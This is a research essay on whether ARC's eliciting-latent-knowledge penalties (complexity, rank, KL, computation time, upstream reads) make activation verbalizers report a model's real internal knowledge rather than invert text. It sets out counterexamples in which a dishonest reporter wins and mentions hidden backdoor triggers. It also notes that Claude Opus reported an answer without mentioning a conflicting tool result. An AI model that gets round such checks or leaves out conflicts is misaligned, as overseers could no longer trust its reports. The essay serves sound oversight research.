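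ARC gives a precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor models individual cells. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid and discards any history that conflicts with its observations.

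The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, not the cells themselves. They explain these counts with a theory of objects. An object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, while one of type A has size 4 and stays still. When objects collide, they turn into something called "Active", which at each step has a 5% chance of decaying to an A and a 2% chance of emitting a D.

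Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D, then adds the probabilities of all histories that have this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator calculates the counts people would see in each history, applies their theory, and reports the probability they would give.

The translator is long only because of its list of patterns, and the simulator only because of the human theory. ARC assumes that a pattern's description grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the theory grows more slowly. As an invented example, suppose there are five types of object, each covering a patch of $n$ cells, and the translator stores one bit per cell. Suppose the theory takes 10,000 bits, plus $\log_2 n$ bits for each object's size.

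| Cells per object | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 bits | 10,016 bits |
| 2,011 | 10,055 bits | 10,055 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | 10,100 bits |

The penalty favors the translator when objects are small and the simulator when they are large, although the questions and answers are the same. A separate reporter for each object only delays this. A translator for D alone stores $n$ bits, while the simulator still needs the whole theory, so the crossover moves from about 2,000 cells to about 10,000. (ARC makes a parallel argument about computation time, which belongs with the next penalty.)

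### Measuring distance from a trained model

The squared norm of all the weights is a poor measure of a verbalizer's complexity, because the verbalizer starts training as a language model with billions of weights. Shrinking them all would mostly damage its ability to write, and the norm would be nearly the same for both kinds of reporter. It makes more sense to penalize how far training moves the weights from their starting values $\theta_0$, for example with $R = \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$.

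Adapters limit this movement in another way. A LoRA adapter freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a product $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. For a square matrix of width $d$, the adapter has $2dr$ trainable parameters instead of $d^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$,

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072, \qquad 4{,}096^2 = 16{,}777{,}216,$$

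so the adapter has 128 times fewer. Weight decay on $A$ and $B$ pulls their product toward zero, which means that anyone who trains an adapter with weight decay is already applying a weak form of ARC's penalty, whatever their reasons.

But even a small adapter has a lot of capacity. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million trainable parameters. Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64 for their open-weight oracles and trained every weight of Claude Haiku 3.5.

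A cap on rank amounts to a penalty of zero up to the limit and infinity beyond it. If both reporters fit under the cap, $R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})$ is zero and the cap has no influence on which one training finds. Any advantage $\varepsilon$ that the simulator gets from mistaken labels then decides the matter. A cap of $r$ helps only if

$$r_{\text{trans}} \le r < r_{\text{sim}},$$

where $r_{\text{trans}}$ and $r_{\text{sim}}$ are the smallest ranks at which each reporter can fit the training data. In ARC's counterexample the order is reversed, so someone who kept lowering the cap would exclude the honest reporter first.

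In at least one case, training an adapter instead of all the weights did not lower the score. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own activations. It scored 49.7 when they trained all the weights and 50.6 with an adapter. The adapter can therefore hold a solution that scores as well as the one full training finds, although we can't tell from the scores whether that solution is a translator.

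The remaining option is a KL penalty, which measures how far the verbalizer's answers have moved from those of the starting model:

$$R_{KL}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{h,q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_r(\cdot \mid h,q)\,\Vert\,p_0(\cdot \mid h,q)\big)\big].$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $q$ is a question, and $p_r$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the trained verbalizer and the starting model give to each answer. This kind of penalty keeps NLA text readable, but it depends only on the answers, so it can't help choose between the two reporters if they give the same answers on the training questions.

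Researchers could compute the KL penalty on unlabelled activations where the reporters disagree. The penalty would then favor whichever answer was closer to the starting model's, and there is no reason to expect that answer to be the honest one. It would be worse to use a reference model that reads the original text, since the penalty would then directly reward answering as a reader of the text would.

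### What the starting weights already contain

ARC's argument for the penalty assumed that modeling human reasoning would add to the simulator's complexity. It doesn't add to a verbalizer's, because a language model has already learned a great deal about how people read and what they conclude. ARC considered a similar possibility in its own setup. A predictor of the world must also predict humans, so the reporter could reuse that part of the predictor, and ARC thinks this is almost inevitable if the two are trained together. ARC set the case aside because even if reuse were blocked, a reporter could learn to model humans by itself, and that might still be simpler than translating.

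Verbalizers normally involve this reuse. If complexity is measured as distance from $\theta_0$, a text inverter is penalized only for learning to recover the text, since it can already read. This removes most of ARC's reason to expect the translator to be simpler.

The translator may also be able to reuse abilities the verbalizer already has. Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model, whose later layers already use the activations that the verbalizer has to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a plain copy wrote nonsense when given a middle-layer activation, but that scaling the activation up helped. They suggest that a large vector may pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. If so, the verbalizer has less to learn in training than it would seem.

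Li, Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They trained several models to describe the kind of text that activates each of a set of sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the models on held-out features, with a judge comparing each description to a reference. They also tested them on ordinary full activations, which were not in the training data. In this second test, another model used the description to predict how strongly each token would activate the direction being described, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, multiplied by 100.

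| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

On full activations, Llama describes its own activations more than twice as well as Qwen does, and it also beats a Llama model almost nine times its size. The untrained copy scores 43.3, not far below the trained one. That score is inflated because it uses the best of five injection strengths for each activation, but it suggests that much of the ability to read activations exists before training.

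The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, not from any special self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B does just as well as Llama 3.1 8B, although they are different models. The 70B model has wider activations, so it needs a matrix to convert between the two sizes. Training that matrix beforehand to make the converted activations resemble the 70B model's own raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8. A verbalizer that starts from a different model has the added complexity of learning a change of coordinates, which a copy of the target doesn't need to learn.

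Copies also need less data. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the total), Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. This fits with the copy having less to learn, though the amount of data needed is only an indirect measure of distance.

The broader literature on whether models have privileged access to themselves is more mixed. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), starting from the target model usually works better than starting from another model, but models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predict other models'. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than explanations from other models do, including stronger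 models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to predict behavior, and each learned to predict the other as well as itself. These last two results count for less here than Li, Guo and colleagues' experiment on activations, because they are about models that work from text, while a verbalizer's advantage comes from recognizing the vectors it receives.

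However, a copy that reads its own activations well can use this ability for either strategy. In Li, Guo and colleagues' main experiment, the model describes which inputs activate a feature, so a model that was good at recovering input text would do well. Their results show that starting from a copy makes activations easier to read in general, but not that it helps the translator more than the inverter.

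ARC's one-question version works better if the reporter does not start as a language model. A linear probe on activations of width 4,096 has 4,097 parameters, which is too few to recover a sentence and reason about it. The probe can still fail if the target represents what people generally believe, because it could learn to read that instead of the target's own beliefs. Using a separate probe for each question also rules out open-ended questions, which were the reason for building verbalizers.

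### Pretraining on the preceding text

Some verbalizers learn to reconstruct text from activations before they learn to answer questions. In the PastLens task, the verbalizer gets an activation and has to reproduce the tokens leading up to it. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar task, context prediction, in which the verbalizer predicts nearby tokens. This task supplies about 600,000 of their training examples. Their Claude oracle predicted only earlier tokens.

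Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how this affects later training. They trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to produce up to 50 preceding tokens, using between 16,000 and 3 million PastLens sequences, then fine-tuned them on Pan's questions. These oracles were often as good as ones that started from an NLA, and they took less compute to train. But on the CoT Hints test, the oracles trained on 2 million and 3 million sequences produced attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question.

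An auditor would notice this failure, though a text inverter that answered questions fluently would be harder to catch. The failure still shows that heavy pretraining can leave a verbalizer so close to inversion that ordinary question training doesn't move it away. A penalty that pulled the weights back toward their values at the end of PastLens training would make this worse.

Measuring distance from the original language model would not fully solve the problem. Suppose that complexity costs simply add up, and that the verbalizer has to keep its ability to do PastLens. Every candidate then pays the cost of inversion, $C_{\text{inv}}$. The simulator pays a further $C_{\text{use}}$ to answer from the recovered text, and the translator pays $C_{\text{map}}$ to connect the target's concepts to words:

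$$R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans}) = (C_{\text{inv}} + C_{\text{use}}) - (C_{\text{inv}} + C_{\text{map}}) = C_{\text{use}} - C_{\text{map}}.$$

The inversion term cancels out. A language model can already answer questions about text, so $C_{\text{use}}$ is probably small, and the penalty favors the simulator unless the term for translation is even smaller. The terms may not simply add, though, because learning to recover text could also teach the verbalizer where the target stores its concepts.

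NLAs have a related problem, caused by the summaries the verbalizer learns to output before reconstruction training (the warm start). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated these summaries by asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model reading the passage must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore starts by learning to output an outside reader's guesses about the target's internal state, which is almost exactly what a human simulator does. Reconstruction training then creates an incentive to depart from those guesses, but a penalty on distance from the warm start would discourage this.

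Leaving out text recovery altogether can hurt performance. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples for Qwen3-8B, and the one that included context prediction did better on most tests. They also made inversion harder without a penalty, by supplying only a single activation in two-thirds of their classification examples. When the oracle gets the whole sequence, it can answer many of the questions by text inversion.

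### Whether the predictor limits the translator's size

ARC thinks there is a limit to how complex the translator can get relative to the predictor. On its informal account, a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and doing so lowers its loss. The predictor must therefore already contain some computation that responds to the fact. ARC hopes that a translator need be no more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus a term for the human's model.

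Let $K(X)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $X$, and let $P$, $T$, $S$ and $H$ be the predictor, translator, simulator and human model. The hope is that $K(T) \le K(P) + K(H) + c$ for some constant $c$. This may well be true, but it isn't enough for the penalty to work, which requires $K(T) < K(S)$. Since $K(S)$ is about $K(H)$, the bound still allows the translator to be longer than the simulator by about $K(P)$.

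The situation improves if the translator can use the predictor's weights for free, as a copy of the target can. ARC also hopes that learning the predictor and translator together is not much harder than learning the predictor alone. One way to write this is $K(P,T) \le K(P) + K(H) + c$. Up to small terms, $K(P,T) = K(P) + K(T \mid P)$, where $K(T \mid P)$ is the translator's length for someone who already has the predictor. So

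$$K(T \mid P) \le K(H) + c.$$

The inequality no longer includes the predictor's size, which removes the reason the translator kept growing. But if the predictor is a language model, it already contains much of $H$, so the simulator also becomes very short. The inequality doesn't determine whether the translator or the simulator is shorter.

In the Game of Life, a translator could avoid storing a D by searching for a pattern of cells that behaves the way people say a D behaves. Its program would hardly grow with the size of the pattern. People's descriptions would have to pick out the right pattern, though. Two different four-cell shapes, the block and the tub, both stay still, so "size 4, still" is not enough to identify an A. The search could also be slow, because an $n$-cell patch has $2^n$ possible patterns and trying them all could take that many steps. If the penalty also counted the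 logarithm of the running time, as some measures of complexity do, the search would add $\log_2 2^n = n$ bits to the penalty, the same as storing the pattern. A neural network with a fixed number of layers couldn't run such a search, so it would have to store the pattern in its weights.

### Concepts that are already close to words

How long a translator has to be for a real language model depends on how the model represents what it knows. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, suggests that part of the translation is very short. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For layer $\ell$, the lens is

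$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over token positions and a thousand prompts. $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for turning final-layer vectors into word scores. The output is a list of words ranked by score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list at several layers.

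For a model of width 4,096, $J_\ell$ would have 16.8 million entries, 128 times as many as the parameters in a rank-16 adapter on one square matrix. But anyone with the target model can compute it with a short program and some ordinary text, without training on labelled examples. For concepts that the lens picks up, translation therefore has a short description given the target model. A verbalizer copied from the target may not need to store the matrix, since its later layers already perform this translation.

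The lens picks up only part of what the model represents. At any one time, only about 25 of its word directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. In the vectors the researchers extracted for single concepts, a median of only 6–7% of the variance lay along the active word directions. Yet this small part had most of the effect when the model put the concept into words. In one experiment, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped in another item before it answered. Swapping the small part moved the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remaining 93% or so did this only 5% of the time, and never when they held the lens readings fixed.

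These figures measure variance, not the number of facts, so they don't mean that 90% of what a model knows is hard to translate. But the model does use some information that the lens doesn't show. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, it correctly produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens readings. The word did appear when a question before the passage asked for the part of speech.

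A verbalizer is usually asked its question after the target has processed its input, so the question can't change the activations. If the relevant property is not in a form close to words, the translator has to learn a new mapping from the rest of the activation. A text inverter can instead recover the sentence and infer that an adjective comes next, as any competent reader would. So a complexity penalty may favor inversion for knowledge that a model uses but doesn't encode in a form close to words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

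### Where this leaves the penalty

ARC's counterexample still holds in the worst case, where the target detects tampering through a complicated combination of thousands of directions, all present in the activations the verbalizer receives. The target uses this combination to make its predictions, so the tampering is part of its latent knowledge, but the answer to every training question follows from the text. The inverter needs a fixed amount of new machinery, while the translator's mapping can be as complicated as the breaker likes. Penalties on distance and rank then favor the inverter, and a KL penalty on the training answers doesn't distinguish the two. The counterexample is easier to construct than it was for ARC's reporter, because the penalty no longer counts the simulator's model of human reasoning.

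For current language models, the penalty could help or hurt. A larger target doesn't obviously make the translator more complex, since the translator usually starts as a copy of the target and many concepts are already close to words. Inversion also adds little complexity when the verbalizer gets an activation for every token, and even less after PastLens training. The penalty is most likely to help when the verbalizer gets few activations, has not been trained to recover text, and is penalized for distance from the original language model instead of a later checkpoint. Even then, someone would have to check the sign of $R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})$. One way would be to build an inverter and a verbalizer known to read planted facts, make sure they do equally well on the same training questions, and compare the smallest adapter each needs.

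## Penalizing the verbalizer's computation time

A verbalizer starts training with a model of human reasoning already in its weights, so that model adds little to a complexity penalty. But running the model takes computation on every question, and ARC next proposes penalizing that computation.

To answer even a single question about the diamond, the human simulator has to run inference over the human's whole Bayes net. The direct translator has less to do, since it can look up what the predictor has already worked out and put it in human terms. ARC's pseudocode reads a clock before and after the reporter answers:

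$$R(r) = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}}.$$

The time penalty affects training only if the reporter's weights control how long it runs. In practice, ARC would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input, since gradient descent can't use a clock reading.

### When simulating is quicker

A bigger predictor causes trouble here too, because the translator may have to examine more variables. ARC imagines a predictor with $10^{13}$ of them, where almost any question could require looking at a great many. Even if each one takes very little work, the total may be large. (In the Game of Life example, the translator has to match every cell of a pattern.)

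That alone doesn't make the penalty fail, because the simulator's running time can grow too. ARC's simulator does the best inference it can, and some inference problems are practically impossible, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message. The translator avoids this work by reusing the predictor's inference, and the time this saves might grow as the predictor gets better.

ARC's counterexample is a training set in which no question requires hard inference. If someone watching the video could answer every question with modest effort, the simulator's running time doesn't grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes $10^8$ steps per question, and the translator has to examine one in every 10,000 of the predictor's variables at one step each. Translation takes $10^6$ steps when the predictor has $10^{10}$ variables, so the penalty favors the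 translator, but it takes $10^9$ steps when the predictor has $10^{13}$, so the penalty favors the simulator. Translation would be faster again if the training questions took the simulator $10^{12}$ steps.

The penalty therefore works only if the training questions are hard and looking up the answer saves more time than any other change to the simulator would. Encrypted messages wouldn't be enough, because the predictor probably can't decrypt them either, so the translator would have nothing to look up. ARC could not rule out that a suitable dataset exists and found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones. ARC would also accept a partial success, in which the fastest reporter has to translate internally but sometimes gives a different answer. That reporter would still contain a direct translator, which ARC hoped to find a way to extract.

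### What a transformer can spend less of

Language models are transformers, which pass every token through all of their layers, however easy the question is. This takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, so a verbalizer with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token. Training changes the weights but not the number of operations, so for answers of the same length, ARC's time penalty would be the same for an honest verbalizer and a text inverter. A time penalty has to depend on something that can vary, such as the number of tokens the verbalizer writes, the number of layers it uses, or its size.

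#### Written tokens

Suppose the question and the placeholders take up 50 tokens. One verbalizer answers with a single token, while another writes 200 tokens of recovered text before answering.

| Strategy | Tokens read and written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 51 | 816 billion |
| Write out the text, then answer | 251 | 4,016 billion |

The second strategy takes about five times as much computation as the first. If the penalty counts only written tokens, the ratio is 201 to 1. Either version of the penalty strongly favors the verbalizer that answers immediately.

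But a text inverter doesn't have to write out the text it recovers. Suppose it receives one activation for each token of the target's input, as Pan's verbalizer often does. It processes all the placeholders in parallel, and its early layers can recover the word at each position. Later layers can then combine these words with the question, as they would when reading ordinary text. The recovered text exists only as vectors inside the network, and the inverter writes a single token, as the honest verbalizer does. Both process 51 tokens, so $R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})$ is zero. Karvonen's yes-or-no questions already call for one-word answers, and this doesn't prevent text inversion.

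#### Layers

Limiting the number of layers restricts this hidden computation more directly. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. Let $d_{\text{read}}$ be the number of layers needed to read an answer from the activations, $d_{\text{inv}}$ the number needed to recover the text, and $d_{\text{solve}}$ the number needed to work out the answer from that text. If recovery has to finish before solving starts, a limit of $L$ layers separates the two strategies when

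$$d_{\text{read}} \le L < d_{\text{inv}} + d_{\text{solve}}.$$

The limit also has to cover the number of tokens the verbalizer writes, because it feeds each one back through its layers. A verbalizer with 15 layers can do at most 15 layers of sequential computation for a one-token answer, but up to 3,000 for a 200-token answer.

Researchers have recently tried to measure this kind of hidden computation to find out how much a model can reason without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm for calculating upper bounds on it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure, roughly the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret. Across open-weight models, this measure correlates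 strongly with the number of layers. The measure is designed so that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it. Adding a penalty to a standard verbalizer's loss therefore wouldn't change its available depth.

Developers could instead remove layers or let the verbalizer stop early. For early stopping, they would attach an output to every layer and train the verbalizer to choose when to answer. The penalty would be the average stopping layer,

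$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}_{h,q}\big[k_r(h,q)\big],$$

where $k_r(h,q)$ is the layer at which verbalizer $r$ answers question $q$ about activations $h$. The weights would then control the running time, as ARC's proposal requires.

If the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, cutting its later layers to limit computation is awkward, because those layers are probably the ones that can already use a middle-layer activation and so are the most useful for translation. It might be better to keep them and insert the activation at a later layer. A 32-layer copy that receives a layer-15 activation at layer 15 has 17 layers left to process it, compared with 32 if the activation enters at the bottom.

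#### Size

A verbalizer with 1 billion parameters needs an eighth as much computation per token as one with 8 billion, and is probably worse at reasoning about any text it recovers. But it can't be a copy of a larger target model, so it has to learn to read unfamiliar activations.

The extreme case is a linear probe, which needs only about 8,000 operations for an activation of width 4,096. It can't carry out a chain of reasoning, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Chalnev in which linear probes classified activations more accurately than a verbalizer trained on reconstruction. A small computation budget might therefore not reduce accuracy when the information has a simple form in the activations.

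### Questions that take work to answer

Most questions in current verbalizer training don't meet ARC's condition. For example, once a language model has the text of a film review, it needs hardly any further computation to tell whether the review is positive, so looking up the target's judgment saves very little computation.

Arithmetic that the target does without writing any steps is much closer to what ARC wanted. If the target has to give the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), its later layers may represent the differences, 14 and 7, and the slope, 2. An honest verbalizer asked for the slope only has to read the 2. A text inverter has to recover all four coordinates exactly, subtract twice and divide. A longer calculation would add to the inverter's work, but the honest verbalizer would still have only one number to read.

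Hard questions help only if the verbalizer also has fewer layers available than the target used to solve them. The target solved the problem in a single pass, and a verbalizer copied from it has the same layers, so it may be able to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target has the answer by layer 20 of 32, recovering the problem takes 4 layers, and reading a finished answer takes 8. Recovering the problem and solving it again would take 24 layers, which fits in a full copy. A 15-layer limit would prevent this but still allow reading the finished answer.

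Training could also include problems that the target gets wrong, with the target's own answer as the label. A verbalizer that solved these correctly would have a higher question-answering loss, even without a time penalty. However, a copy of the target that solves the problem again might make the same mistake, so these labels wouldn't fully replace the limit on layers.

To choose the questions, developers would need to know what a model can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates how long a person would take on math problems that a model solves half the time in a single pass. The human times are rough estimates generated by Claude Opus 4.5 for a typical participant in the AIME, an American high-school competition. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the approach to 43 benchmarks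 in different domains. Similar measurements on verbalizers with fewer layers could identify problems that the target can solve and the verbalizer can't.

Suitable questions don't have to involve arithmetic. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and tests whether a verbalizer can reveal each writer's native language. Inferring that language could help the target predict the next word. A text inverter would have to recover small quirks of grammar and vocabulary from across the essay, which would be difficult from a few activations. But recognizing a language from such clues probably takes few sequential steps, so a limit on layers would help less than it does with arithmetic.

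### Can verbalizers report mental arithmetic?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a verbalizer on such problems with a time limit. The closest evidence is from *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (June 2026), which tested existing verbalizers on math problems the target model solved in one forward pass. It covers NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B.

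The researchers used about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of the format and five copies of the problem, and the target had to answer immediately. Each NLA described the activation at the last position before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the target's layers. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it indicated the target's answer, method and intermediate values.

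Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. Many of the failures were probably guesses with no reasoning to report, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of these.

| What the NLA's description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's answer, among others or alone | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
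| The target's answer as the clear favorite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps leading to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Qwen2.5's NLA did much worse than the other two. Gemma's NLA produced one of the best descriptions in the evaluation on the slope problem, giving the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, although it also listed 1.5 as a possible value. On a problem about the price of soup, Llama's NLA described dividing 166 by 4, which has nothing to do with the question.

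NLAs rarely explained mistakes. One problem asked for the smallest $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, and the NLA's explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. This may not reflect real insight into Gemma's error, because Opus 4.7 produced the same explanation from the problem and the wrong answer alone. When the researchers asked Gemma to make up descriptions from the same information, three out of ten mentioned Carmichael numbers.

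The researchers also edited mistakes out of descriptions and steered Gemma with the resulting change in the reconstructed activation. This corrected the answer on 11 of 65 problems, but steering with a vector from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was apparently enough to change some answers.

#### Inventing the steps

The activation oracle for Qwen3 is the clearest apparent case of a verbalizer solving the problem itself. When it received activations from the text of the problem, it reliably wrote good-looking solutions that reached the correct answer. It seemed to do so just as often when the target had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it in its written answer. A penalty on written tokens would count heavily against this strategy.

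The researchers also tried hiding the problem text from the oracle. They had the target fill its reasoning space with the letter x before answering, then gave the oracle only the activations from those positions. Some of the oracle's explanations now looked like real reports of the calculation. Others were fluent solutions to a different problem, occasionally with the right answer. The scores for this oracle are less reliable because the graders sometimes skipped their own reasoning and gave marks that were too high.

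It is less clear that the NLAs invented their steps. They described correct answers much better than wrong ones, as we would expect if they combined a guess about the problem with a guess about the answer, since it is easier to invent a route to a correct answer. Correct answers are also easier to predict, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among Gemma's predictable answers across the full dataset, the descriptions showed reasonably coherent reasoning for 27% of the correct answers and one in 26 of the wrong ones.

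On the other hand, few NLA descriptions restated the problem in enough detail to solve it. An NLA could still have recovered more of the problem from the activations than its description included. If the NLA was solving problems itself, we might expect it to give the correct answer when the target was wrong. In those cases, Gemma's NLA mentioned the correct answer 24% of the time and Llama's 10%, though rarely as the clear favorite. The target might have represented the correct answer as a candidate but output a different one, or the NLA might have computed the correct answer itself.

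The information might also have been missing from the activation. In a small follow-up, linear probes on the last layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time. At the layer the NLA read, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so they may have missed information that was there. But if Gemma hadn't computed its answer by that layer, even a perfectly honest verbalizer would have scored badly.

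The low scores are weak evidence about whether a time penalty would work, because these verbalizers had no limit on computation beyond their usual text length and nobody had trained them to report intermediate results.

In a more encouraging case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers traced which internal features influenced the output, and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was reading the problem. This confirms that the answer was present in the activations for the NLA to read, but an NLA that recovered the problem could also have computed the answer itself.

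### Less information but plenty of computation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conjecture that an NLA has less room for fresh inference because it receives only one activation. This is partly right. An inverter can't redo a calculation if it can't recover the numbers, and Li and colleagues' experiments showed that inversion works badly from a single activation. But the conjecture doesn't apply to the verbalizers that receive activations from every token.

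But receiving less information doesn't reduce the computation available. An NLA is a full copy of the target and writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For a 27-billion-parameter model such as Gemma, this comes to

$$500 \times 2 \times 27\text{ billion} = 27\text{ trillion operations},$$

which is 500 times what the target spends on one token. An NLA can do a lot of reasoning with this, and sometimes it needs only a couple of words to start from. One problem in the evaluation asked how many diagonals an octagon has. If the activation contains only "octagon" and "diagonals", a verbalizer can recall the formula $n(n-3)/2$ and write the answer, 20, whether or not the target used that formula.

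Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation contains. One could test this by reducing the number of tokens and layers available to the verbalizer. If the verbalizer is solving problems itself, its accuracy on calculations should fall faster than its accuracy on facts planted in the target.

### When honest answers are slow

A time penalty can also make honest verbalizers worse. Explaining why a model abandoned a line of reasoning takes more words than naming a number, and it may require information from many activations. A penalized verbalizer might shorten its explanation by leaving out the part an auditor needs. Exempting the final answer from the penalty would help, but an inverter could then reconstruct the text inside its answer and present it as an explanation.

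An honest verbalizer may also need time before it answers. If a property depends on a complicated combination of directions, the verbalizer might have to extract several pieces and put them together, either over many layers or by writing notes to itself. A penalty strong enough to discourage text inversion would discourage this too.

It would probably be safer to apply the strict limit only to short questions with known answers, such as arithmetic, and to train the verbalizer on longer explanations without it. But this relies on the verbalizer continuing to read the activations when it writes explanations, and training does not reward it for doing so once the limit is gone.

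Quick answers would also make NLAs more practical to run on long transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million tokens of output.

### The worst case and current models

ARC's counterexample still holds for verbalizers in the worst case. The breaker can describe a target that spreads its evidence of tampering across hundreds of activations. The verbalizer receives all of these activations but needs many layers to combine the evidence. If the training questions are easy, recovering the text and answering from it takes fewer layers than honest translation, so any limit strict enough to exclude the inverter also excludes the translator. With a standard verbalizer that gives one-token answers, the breaker doesn't need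 such a target, because the inverter and the translator use the same amount of computation.

Hard training questions make the breaker's job more difficult, but a verbalizer could still look up the target's results on arithmetic, where this saves time, and answer everything else as a reader of the text would. It would be as fast as an honest verbalizer on the hard questions and possibly faster on the easy ones. It would also contain a translator, as ARC hoped, but only for arithmetic, which would not help detect tampering.

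For current language models, penalizing computation time looks more promising than penalizing complexity. Limiting the number of tokens a verbalizer writes should discourage it from solving problems in writing, as the Qwen3 oracle seemed to do. A verbalizer with fewer layers than the target needed for a long calculation may also be unable to repeat it. Neither prediction has direct experimental support. Before trying the penalty, researchers would have to check that the target has finished the calculation by the layer the verbalizer reads. For Gemma, the probe results suggest that they would need a later layer than the one its NLA uses.

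## Making the verbalizer reuse the target model's computation

A time penalty applies to the reporter's own computation, but the reporter can read anything in the predictor's state without penalty. A human simulator can therefore read the finished video without being penalized for the computation that went into predicting it. ARC's next proposal penalizes that computation too.

The predictor computes its variables in sequence and ends with the predicted video, because no further computation is needed after that. ARC calls late variables *downstream* and early ones *upstream*. The predictor has to compute the diamond's location before it can predict footage of the diamond, so an honest reporter can read an upstream variable, and a reporter that depends on the video itself looks suspicious.

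Under the proposal, the reporter chooses a set $S$ of the predictor's variables to read for each question, and the penalty is

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{pred}}(S) + C_{\text{rep}}\big],$$

where $C_{\text{pred}}(S)$ is the computation the predictor needs to produce everything in $S$, and $C_{\text{rep}}$ is the reporter's own computation. Without the second term, the reporter could read the raw inputs, which cost nothing to produce, and work everything out again for itself.

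ARC illustrates this with a robber who takes the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that affects what a human believes.

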